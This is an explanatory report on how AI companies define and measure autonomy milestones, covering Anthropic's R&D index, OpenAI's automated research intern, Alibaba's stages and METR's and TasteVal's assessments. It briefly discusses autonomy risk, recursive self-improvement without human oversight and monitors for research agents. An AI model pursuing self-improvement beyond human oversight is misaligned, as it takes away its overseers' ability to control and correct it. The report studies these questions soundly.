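Only the part of Amodei's definition about long tasks directly concerns working without people, and there he compares the system to "a smart employee". Someone still assigns the work and answers questions about it. A system that chose its own research problems would go beyond the definition.

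"Weeks" is ambiguous here too, and the two readings differ greatly because the copies work so fast. A job that would take a person two 40-hour weeks would take a copy 8 hours at 10 times human speed, or 48 minutes at 100 times. But a copy that itself ran for two weeks without a break would do 84 to 840 weeks of one person's work, or roughly 1.6 to 16 years. Amodei notes that slow software and the physical world could hold the copies back, so they would often get less done than this.

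Although the number of copies doesn't measure autonomy, since a million chatbots could all wait for questions, it limits how closely people can supervise them. If each of a million copies asked one question a day and a person could answer a hundred a day, the company would need 10,000 people to reply. To get the full benefit of the copies, an organisation would probably have to let them do a lot unsupervised.

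Amodei also writes about "autonomy risks", meaning the danger that AI systems act on goals of their own. An agent that works alone for a week on exactly what its user wanted is highly autonomous under the definition, but poses none of this danger during that week.

### How far had Claude got by late 2026?

Claude reached the "assists" stage, but almost any useful chatbot would have, and the stage was already over when Anthropic published the timeline. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own work, describes how staff in the chatbot period generated short pieces of code and copied them into their text editors.

 

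Claude partly met the "collaborates" stage in 2025 and clearly met it, for software, in 2026. Its time horizon, as measured by METR, was about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. Claude was less dependable on the most open-ended coding work, where its success rate, as judged by another Claude model, rose 50 percentage points in six months to 76% in May 2026.

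Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work (Bishop, 2026). This division of decisions fits the word "collaborates" well.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out ways to track how much AI research and development AI does. One is an index that uses five levels from the research organisation Epoch AI: no AI involvement, AI assists, AI collaborates, AI leads, and full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, and none was fully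 autonomous.

Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks drawn from July's work records and other internal documents. Claude investigated how people and AI did the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. A model may overrate models from its own family, but a constant bias probably wouldn't produce a rise from under 1% to 26%.

Outside evidence is limited. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data that autumn and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This estimate is about capability and doesn't confirm the 26%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

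The index uses "leads" where the 2025 timeline uses "pioneers", and Anthropic presents the two very differently. It presented pioneering as something for customers to look forward to. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the move from collaborating to leading as a risk, because AI would make more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

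### Has Claude become a pioneer?

In mathematics, Claude met the 2027 description early. In July 2026, Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture by finding a counterexample, as nocode.tech reported. The conjecture held that any polynomial function passing a certain test can be undone by another polynomial function. Mathematicians had been trying to settle it since 1939, so the result fits the description of work that "would have taken teams years".

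A result in physics followed in September. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes how von Hippel challenged AI companies to solve a problem from theoretical physics, his former field, and how Claude solved it within about a month. The task was to calculate a quantity that describes how particles scatter, in a simplified theory that physicists use as a testing ground. Each additional "loop" makes the calculation more precise and much harder. Von Hippel wanted a problem that researchers knew in principle how to solve but that seemed out of reach because of the amount of computation. He wrote the account as a guest post for Anthropic, but he had set the challenge himself.

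Other results match the 2027 wording less closely. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes Claude designing small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Designing these proteins used to take engineers months per target, and specialised models had already made it much faster.

The clearest example of *independent* research is less of a breakthrough. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. But Anthropic says that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring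 rules, and that the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

The "pioneers" stage is too vague to judge as a claim about AI in general. Anthropic didn't specify how many breakthroughs it would take, in how many fields, or who would choose the problems. In June 2026, Anthropic still saw large gaps between Claude and people in choosing problems.

One of its experiments suggests those gaps may be narrowing. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked various models for a better next step. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly, so the figures can be used to compare models with each other but not to conclude that Claude has better judgement than researchers.

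### What happened to the 2027 date?

Amodei's forecasts for powerful AI have stayed close to the timeline. In January 2026 he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he called it likely if AI's scaling laws (the regular improvement that comes with more computing power) held for another year or two. That points to between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

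Claude had some of the properties by then. It could use a computer and the internet, and do tasks of several hours. Anthropic expected tasks that take a person days to become possible in 2026, and tasks that take weeks in 2027. In November Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explained how customers could build agents that run indefinitely and decide when to act. Such agents are more autonomous because nobody has to start each task, but this doesn't show that they can do longer tasks.

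Amodei's June essay also treats collaboration as worth preserving. He writes that Anthropic constantly looks for ways to give people "as active a role as possible" in working with AI as it advances. The 2025 timeline, by contrast, showed collaboration as an intermediate stage in Claude's development.

By June Anthropic had a newer list of stages, describing how its own staff build AI. It goes from chatbots to coding agents to autonomous agents, which can delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, "closing the loop", dated "20XX?", agents could build and train models themselves. This is the fullest form of recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Anthropic says it isn't inevitable, and in one of its scenarios people still set research directions while AI does most of the rest. In December Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, took a firmer position in *Measuring model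 capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), writing that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

### Alibaba's path to superintelligence

American companies aren't the only ones to describe progress this way. On 24 September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese online retail and cloud computing company Alibaba, set out three stages on the way to artificial superintelligence, or AI that surpasses people. The English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* gives them as:

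- "Emergence of Intelligence", in which AI learns from humans by training on their writing
- "Autonomous Action", in which AI assists humans by breaking down complex tasks, using tools and acting in the digital and physical worlds
- "Self-Iteration", in which AI surpasses humans by learning from raw data and improving itself

Wu placed the industry in the middle stage but acknowledged that agents still mostly handled short, standardised tasks. He counted even autonomous action at this stage as assistance, because people define the goals. Anthropic's timeline puts assistance before independent work.

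Self-iteration depends partly on better data. Wu's example was a car company's chief executive, who plans next year's model from customer surveys and meetings. An AI with direct access to all the vehicles' data might design a far better car. Self-iteration also depends on models learning to build their own training systems and upgrade their own designs, which is close to what Anthropic called "closing the loop" nine months later.

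In September Wu had described AGI as inevitable but still to come. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that six weeks later, in November, he renamed the stages intelligent emergence, AGI and superintelligence, and said the industry was entering the second. It was easy to start calling the current stage AGI because Wu had given no test for either.

Alibaba also has a commercial reason to expect heavy use of agents, because it sells the computing power they need. Wu suggested that each person might one day rely on the equivalent of 100 AI chips running constantly. ChinaTalk's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* (2025) described the speech as the first serious promotion of superintelligence by a major Chinese technology company. Alibaba may therefore have borrowed some of its thinking from American companies, and one speech is weak evidence that Chinese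 companies reached these ideas independently.

### What each company puts last

Of the schemes below, only Google DeepMind's ends with autonomy itself. OpenAI and Alibaba put agents in the middle and end with something agents might make possible. In Alibaba's last stage and the newer of Anthropic's two schemes, humans would have a smaller role specifically in building AI.

| Scheme | Last stage | What people still do | Date |
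|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's autonomy levels (2023) | Fully autonomous AI | Answer when the AI consults them | None |
| OpenAI's five levels (2024) | AI that can do the work of an organisation | Not specified | None |
| Anthropic's timeline (2025) | Breakthroughs that would take teams years | Not specified | 2027 |
| Google's universal assistant (2025), a goal with no numbered stages | An assistant that plans and acts on any device | Delegate everyday tasks | None |
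| Alibaba's path (2025) | AI that improves itself and surpasses people | Work alongside AI | None |
| Anthropic's stages of AI development (2026) | Agents that build and train new models | Oversee the process, if Kaplan's condition holds | "20XX?" |

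## What is OpenAI's automated research intern, and was the goal met?

OpenAI didn't attach dates to its five levels, but it later set dates for two milestones. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman acknowledged that the company "may totally fail at this goal" but thought the public should know about it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

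The new goals were partly a substitute for AGI as a target. When asked when AGI would arrive, Altman said the term was overloaded and that he would rather build an automated researcher and "define what that means" (full answer in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*). He had given much the same reason for adopting the five levels a year earlier.

### How an intern differs from a researcher

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that in October 2025 Pachocki wanted the intern to handle packages of work from start to finish and reliably propose follow-on experiments. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described the more advanced AI researcher as fully autonomous and able to run independent research projects.

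Pachocki explained the difference more clearly in a spring 2026 podcast interview, available as an edited transcript in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He said it lies in how long the system can work autonomously and how specific its task has to be. He didn't expect any system that year to handle an instruction like "Go solve alignment". An intern would instead get a particular idea for improving a model, or a request to run an evaluation differently.

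Suppose someone at OpenAI suspects that duplicate web pages in the training data are making a model worse. An automated intern could test this by removing the duplicates, training two small models and comparing them. An automated researcher could start from a request to make better use of the training data, think of removing duplicates itself, and abandon the idea after a week if it wasn't working.

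Longer tasks also tend to be less specific. Pachocki pointed out that if a maths problem takes a year to solve, it may be clear what counts as a solution but very unclear what to do on the first day. A system that works for months has to make many decisions that its instructions don't cover.

The intern was an ambitious goal when OpenAI set it. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, published soon after the livestream, describes AI systems that can do software tasks that take a person more than an hour. Three eight-hour days of research is roughly twenty times as much work, and OpenAI gave itself less than a year to get there.

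By July 2026, at least one senior OpenAI researcher thought the company was close to meeting the goal. Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's latest announced model, over a human research intern for most tasks. Brown was only giving his own preference. Comparing the model with real interns would be a natural test of the goal, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published such a test.

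### What OpenAI measured

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a person a few days. Its evidence was several measures of how its research staff use coding agents, mainly its own product Codex.

| What OpenAI reported | What it measures | What it leaves out |
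|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August | Hours that agents ran, divided by hours that people worked | Whether the agents produced anything useful |
| More than $600 of model use a day for the median researcher, and more than $7,000 at the 90th percentile | How much researchers used models, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers | What the use cost OpenAI and what it achieved |
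| A record number of experiments per active experimenter in August | How many experiments each person who ran any got through | Whether the experiments taught anyone anything |
| Success rates that mostly rose from January to July | How often agents completed the tasks people gave them, grouped by human time | Tasks nobody delegated or whose outcome was unclear |
| One or more interventions in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | How often a person had to step in | How long the person spent |

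The first three rows of the table mainly measure activity. In late March the median researcher used only $14 of inference a day, according to Tunguz (2026), so usage rose more than fortyfold in under five months. This is good evidence that researchers came to find agents worth using. But an agent that gets stuck and keeps trying the same thing also increases usage, and researchers presumably don't pay for it themselves.

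The number of experiments is a closer measure of research, though OpenAI cautioned that its available computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. If each person had twice as much compute and ran twice as many experiments, agents might have contributed nothing. OpenAI found that the rise coincided with greater use of Codex, but it didn't publish an estimate of how much each factor contributed. The number of experiments reached a record in August, even though OpenAI had restricted some training that summer.

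The decline in researchers asking colleagues for technical help may be more convincing evidence. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel staffed by people. Researchers want their experiments fixed, so they would probably have gone back to asking people if the agents' help were poor.

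OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to study to communicating results. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

This suggests that people kept the planning for themselves, but OpenAI counted tokens, which is a poor way to measure who did the planning because a plan is much shorter than the program that carries it out. If an agent wrote a 500-token plan and then 50,000 tokens of code, planning would make up about 1% of its output even if the agent had made every important decision. OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue is better evidence.

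### Why 3.1 agent-workdays are not 3.1 extra researchers

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so an agent left on for 24 hours runs for three agent-workdays while its user works one eight-hour day. At 3.1 agent-workdays, the agents run for 24.8 hours for every 8 hours a person works.

Here is an invented day for one researcher at that rate.

| What the agents did | Agent running time | Time a person would have needed |
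|---|---|---|
| Watched a training run overnight and found nothing wrong | 12 hours | 15 minutes of occasional checks |
| Tried to fix one bug, with three agents working separately and one succeeding | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| Wrote a new evaluation | 1.8 hours | 6 hours |
| Analysed an experiment and got it wrong | 5 hours | Nothing saved |
| Total | 24.8 hours | 8.25 hours |

The researcher also spent 1.5 hours writing instructions and checking results, and another hour discovering that the analysis was wrong. The agents therefore saved 5.75 hours of human work, or about 0.7 of a workday. The ratio could also understate how much work agents do. If the evaluation would have taken a person two weeks, the agents would have replaced far more than three workdays in the same 24.8 hours of running time.

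The human side of the ratio is also imprecise, because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

Even if the time savings are real, research as a whole would speed up by less than coding does. If coding takes half of a project and agents make it 3.1 times as fast, the project takes about 66% of its former time (0.5 + 0.5/3.1), a speed-up of about 1.5 times. If coding became instantaneous, the project would still take half as long as before. Thomas Kwa of METR applied this kind of reasoning to Anthropic's rising code output, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate, and possibly computing power, to become the main bottlenecks.

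A figure OpenAI published in November comes closer to measuring replacement. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken at face value, this means six people with agents are worth ten without, so the agents add about two thirds of a person for each of the six. The answers are guesses about an imaginary trade, but they imply a much smaller contribution than the agents' running time suggests, which by October was 5.7 workdays per researcher per day.

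### How often the agents succeed

Success rates are more directly relevant to the intern's definition, which is about completing tasks. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had succeeded, used only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, and grouped them by how long they would probably have taken a person. These times are only estimates, unlike most of METR's.

The September account described the trend but gave few numbers in its text. According to the November update, agents finished 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

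These averages combine tasks with very different success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The average can therefore rise even if the agents don't improve. For example, if researchers delegated only these two kinds of task and monitoring went from 20% of the tasks to 60%, overall success would rise from about 36% to 57%. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks did change, so better models and better choices about what to delegate could both have contributed.

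A "few days" of human work is also longer than any task-length band that OpenAI discussed in September or that these reports of the November update cover. METR's curve gives a rough estimate for longer tasks. If agents succeed on 46% of three-hour tasks and 35% of six-hour tasks, the curve predicts about 18% at 24 hours, or three working days. The true figure could be quite different, because two points are very few for fitting a curve and researchers may choose their longest tasks unusually carefully. But it would be surprising if agents could usually finish such tasks alone.

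The definition of an automated research intern allows human direction. In the September data, people had often stepped in even on tasks that succeeded. Those interventions could have been anything from approving a command to rescuing a failed experiment.

### Did OpenAI meet its own goal?

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. That description is fair. OpenAI's judgement might still be right, but outsiders can't reproduce it because they don't have the tasks or the records of what the agents did.

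The September definition wasn't entirely new, however. Greverse, a much weaker source than OpenAI's own account, summarised Pachocki's plan that spring as a system for specific research problems that would take a person several days. The task length therefore seems to have stayed about the same for six months, but the description of the human role changed. In March, OpenAI was planning "an autonomous AI research intern" (Arnett, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*), and by September the intern worked "under human direction".

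OpenAI could reasonably reply that the intern was always meant to have a supervisor. Pachocki had said in spring that people would still supply the specific idea, and "under human direction" could mean just that. Under this reading, the intern is autonomous once somebody has given it a clear task. The intervention data make this reading harder to accept, because people often still helped after the task had begun.

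The October 2025 version of the goal also included reliably proposing follow-on experiments, which the September definition omits. The success data don't measure this. In interviews for the November update, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex had helped generate important insights into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Agents may therefore have begun to meet this part of the goal shortly after the deadline, though helping with some insights isn't the same as reliably proposing good experiments.

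OpenAI probably met the goal as it worded it in September. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so it is easy to satisfy. A system "can" do tasks of a few days if it sometimes succeeds at them with help. It would be strange if agents that finish a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone never managed this. The published data fall well short of showing that OpenAI had built an intern able to do several days' worth of research reliably and without help.

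#### The intern and level 3

The intern resembles level 3 of OpenAI's five levels, which Bloomberg described as agents that work for several days. But the few days in the intern's description refer to the length of a task, while Bloomberg's several days most naturally refer to how long the agent keeps working.

An agent could therefore be an intern without fitting Bloomberg's description. For example, it might reproduce a complicated experiment in three hours, with two corrections from a researcher, when a person would have needed three days. The price checker from the first section fits the description but isn't an intern, since no research team would use it as one.

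Pachocki said in the spring interview that OpenAI wasn't very far from models that could work autonomously for a couple of days. OpenAI didn't define its goal as having such models by September, so it could honestly say it had an intern without saying whether it had reached level 3 as Bloomberg described it.

### The changing goal for 2028

OpenAI has also described the automated researcher in several ways, and the date is the most stable part of the plan.

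| Date | What the system would do | What people would do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Run research projects, from forming hypotheses to writing up results | Provide limited supervision |
| March 2026 | Use many agents to tackle problems too large for people | Not specified |
| June 2026 | A significant fraction of OpenAI's research | Work "in tandem" with AI |
| September 2026 | Further progress in deep learning and alignment | Supervise |

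The first and third descriptions call for different tests. In October 2025 OpenAI wanted a system that could take a project from beginning to end. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) likewise described original research from start to finish. OpenAI could test this by giving the system a project and waiting to see whether it finishes.

The June version of the goal is for agents to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research. Agents could meet it by writing all the code and watching all the training runs, even if they never chose a research question. OpenAI may already be fairly close, depending on how it measures the fraction. If it built a system that ran excellent projects alone but was too expensive to use often, it could meet the October version but not the June one.

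In September OpenAI returned to describing a single automated researcher and made human supervision part of the goal. The October 2025 description had already included "limited" supervision, so this is less of a retreat from full autonomy than it sounds. OpenAI did have strong reasons to sound cautious, because safety incidents that summer had led it to pause some training. The September wording would allow almost any amount of autonomy between none and full, since a person who reads one report a month and a person who approves every experiment are both supervising.

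Altman promised to define "automated researcher". OpenAI could still do so before March 2028, just over a year away, by publishing what kind of project the system must complete, how often it must succeed and how much help it may have. Otherwise the company will again define the goal and judge the result at about the same time.

### Evidence from outside OpenAI

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic is the nearest thing to an outside check on a company's claims that AI can do parts of AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data over eleven weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of model improvement had roughly doubled, based on a broad index of benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval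 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

METR called that share substantially uncertain, and had no comparison group of researchers working without AI. When it included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is less cautious, and thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's assessment supports the general idea that agents are speeding up AI research, but it can't show that OpenAI's agents qualify as interns.

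*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests something closer to an intern's job. It measures how well AI models design experiments and learn from the results, which Jaffe and Sherburn call experimental research taste. They wrote eight research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and defending a model against malicious prompts, and kept them private so that no model could have seen the answers.

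The model under test describes an experiment, a separate coding agent writes all the code, runs it and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. The coding agent is the same for every model, so a model can't do well just by being a better programmer. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one graphics chip or 120 hours in total.

Jaffe and Sherburn gave the same problems, coding agent and limits to 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each as the baseline. The experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and couldn't use AI to design or interpret their experiments. The main measure is a ratio:

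compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs ÷ computing time the model needs

for both to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At 2.3, it would need about 17 hours of computing to match what the expert achieved with 40 hours. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person. Most of the human cost was salary at $119 an hour, which suggests that experts spent about 70 hours on each attempt, perhaps including time waiting for results. The tasks therefore took experts at least a few days. The model chose its experiments without human direction.

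This is better evidence of intern-level research than OpenAI's usage data, although the model came from Anthropic. It also covers proposing follow-on experiments, which OpenAI included in 2025 but left out of its September definition. Frontier models' multipliers had doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every fourteen months before that.

Progress did not speed up when measured only by the quality of models' final answers, ignoring how quickly they reached them. By that measure, performance relative to experts doubled about every 14.6 months. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky one. The experts with the strongest attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement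 was real.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in the models' work. They had a model label 540 of the solutions that models chose to submit, and none contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. Most of the better solutions combined known methods. None of the human experts' submissions contained an invented component either, so this isn't a clear difference between models and people. Good research on a problem of this size may not need a new component.

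The problems were also more clearly defined than most research problems, because each came with a fast, reliable score of the model's progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models on four of the problems, the models' multipliers roughly halved, though with so few problems the drop could have been chance. Every experiment ran on one chip, whereas OpenAI trains its main models on enormous numbers of them.

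TasteVal assigns every model a problem, so it doesn't measure whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. Pachocki's intern doesn't need that ability, because a person supplies the task. His automated researcher would need much more of it to do anything useful with an instruction as vague as "Go improve model capability".

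## What changes inside a company when autonomy is the milestone?

OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher could change the company long before March 2028, even if OpenAI never reaches it. Managers can assign people to the goal, reserve computer chips for it and drop products that don't contribute. Outsiders see only some of these decisions. The table ranks four kinds of evidence about the decisions, from most to least informative.

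| Kind of evidence | Example from OpenAI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A named executive says what the company is giving up | The chief scientist's explanation of why mathematics isn't a priority | No figures for people or chips |
| A documented reorganisation | One product organisation for ChatGPT and Codex | Shows who is in charge, but not how much work changed |
| Reports from unnamed staff and leaked memos | The "code red" of December 2025 | Outsiders get fragments and can't check them |
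| Inference from launches and closures | The end of the Sora video app | Several motives could explain the same decision |

A statement of priorities belongs at the top only if it says what the company chose not to get better at. Any company can call a project its most important one, but this admission is easier to believe because it is less flattering.

### Research organised around one goal

In March 2026 OpenAI made the automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years, as Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. The goal was meant to combine several strands of research, including reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally). These could serve one project because an AI researcher has to think through a problem and run experiments, and people need ways to find out what it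 is doing when they aren't following every step.

A shared goal doesn't prove that anyone's work changed. A team studying reasoning could have continued the same experiments and described them as steps towards the automated researcher. The effect is even harder to isolate with Codex, which Pachocki called a very early version of that researcher, because improving it serves both OpenAI's paying customers and its research goal.

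The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that the intern was Pachocki's main focus that spring and that he wanted to bring tools like Codex into new scientific fields. He still made the harder decisions himself. AI could finish an experiment in a weekend that used to take him a week of coding, but he didn't think it was ready to design a complex system alone.

The clearest trade-off came six months later, when Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI could probably make its models better at mathematics research by concentrating on it, but added that "we do not prioritize this direction". OpenAI's reason was the urgency it felt about recursive self-improvement (RSI) and about automating alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

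OpenAI tries to work out which skills will matter most over the next few years, and the automated researcher is a large part of its answer. A company that wanted the most visible progress for its effort might well have put more into mathematics. Pachocki says that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure, and a computer can often check a proof.

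The trade-off is between subjects, though, not between agents and tool-like systems. More work on mathematics could have produced an agent that spends weeks on a proof, or a system that answers one hard question at a time. So Pachocki's essay is good evidence that the research goal influences which abilities OpenAI works on, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI values independence for its own sake. OpenAI also didn't neglect mathematics when it gave it a lower priority. GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, had helped improve a result about prime numbers.

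Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He compares this with a decision from around 2017, when OpenAI saw that its projects kept improving with more computing power. It sought far more computing power than it had planned, and organised its research around a few directions that could use it. OpenAI was therefore already concentrating on a few large bets several years before it drew up its five levels.

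Pachocki says OpenAI's focus on recursive self-improvement doesn't mean that greatly accelerating the field is the right collective choice. He hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until they have shared safety standards.

Some of OpenAI's safety research is also directed at recursive self-improvement (RSI). *Hello World*, the first post on OpenAI's alignment blog, says the company studies how to develop and deploy AI safely, "in particular AI capable of recursive self-improvement". Someone who builds a monitor for research agents may be helping OpenAI to automate research and people to keep control of it. So even an exact count of staff working towards RSI would not show how many were trying to make agents more independent.

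### A detour to the chatbot, then one product organisation

OpenAI directed its product teams away from autonomous agents about five weeks after the livestream announcing the research intern. On 1 December 2025, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" over ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he wanted a "surge" to improve the chatbot and told staff to delay other work, including autonomous agents and advertising.

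The Associated Press (2025) listed the delayed projects as advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. According to *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents* in Becker's Hospital Review, OpenAI would shift staff and attention to making ChatGPT faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer a wider range of questions. Most of these improvements would make ChatGPT a better tool without making it more independent.

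The reports agree, but they are less independent than they seem. The Wall Street Journal saw the memo, and several other outlets relied on its account, while Bloomberg also had its own unnamed source. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that Altman was delaying the projects, not scrapping them. The agents named in the reports were consumer products, so the memo doesn't show that OpenAI slowed its work on the research intern.

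Google had released Gemini 3 about two weeks earlier. Goldman (2025) pointed out that Google had declared its own "code red" three years before, when ChatGPT seemed to threaten its search engine. Both companies rushed to protect their best-known products. OpenAI had set a date for its goal of autonomous research, but it still moved people away from agents when its chatbot was under threat.

By March 2026 agents were gaining priority again. Axios reported in *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, had told employees the company was "orienting aggressively" towards productivity and pausing its "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business users. Her job title also changed to "AGI Deployment", according to TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*, though this is weak evidence, since a company can rename a job without changing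 it.

OpenAI's leaders also divided their work differently. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Altman would hand oversight of safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and oversight of security to Greg Brockman, leaving himself more time to raise money and secure data centres. This is stronger evidence that computing power had become scarce than that autonomy was changing how the company worked.

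The largest known reorganisation followed that spring. Brockman, who had been running product strategy on an interim basis since early April, took it over permanently. The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman* reports that he put ChatGPT, Codex and the API, which other developers use to access OpenAI's models, into a single product organisation. In a memo that Wired saw, Brockman said OpenAI would invest in "a single agentic platform" and merge ChatGPT and Codex into one experience.

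This is the best evidence that agents changed how OpenAI organises its staff. It shows which groups merged, why they merged and who was in charge, but not how many engineers changed jobs or whether the ChatGPT team spent less time on ordinary questions and answers afterwards.

In June, unnamed current and former employees said OpenAI was rebuilding ChatGPT because it was convinced that the future belonged to autonomous agents, according to Fortune (2026), which was summarising another newspaper's story. Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees OpenAI's core products, said the company wanted to build "your own personal agent" for all parts of life, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*. As reported, neither Sottiaux's comments nor Brockman's memo mentioned the five levels.

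Departments that don't build AI also began using agents. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says that nearly all of the company's teams, including sales and finance, use its agents. The finance team reportedly now closes the monthly accounts and prepares forecasts in hours instead of days. This source is a product announcement, and it doesn't say how often the agents made mistakes or how long people spent checking their work.

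### How quickly compute moves

When OpenAI announced the intern and the researcher in October 2025, it planned to run them on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East also reported that OpenAI planned about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, at a total cost of ownership of about $1.4 trillion. That capacity would presumably serve OpenAI's customers as well as its research, so the $1.4 trillion isn't a budget for the automated researcher alone.

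The number of GPUs alone also doesn't show how much the plan would change OpenAI's use of computing power. OpenAI's human researchers already use chips to train models and test ideas. If an agent took over an experiment that a person would have run anyway, the same chips would do the same calculation. The plan would shift resources if the agents ran additional experiments or used a lot of computing power to think about their experiments.

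In August 2026, OpenAI shifted chips from one group of models to others within a week of restricting that group. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, so OpenAI required researchers to run it in more secure environments. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the decline. These figures come from OpenAI's September account of research acceleration and cover reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well.

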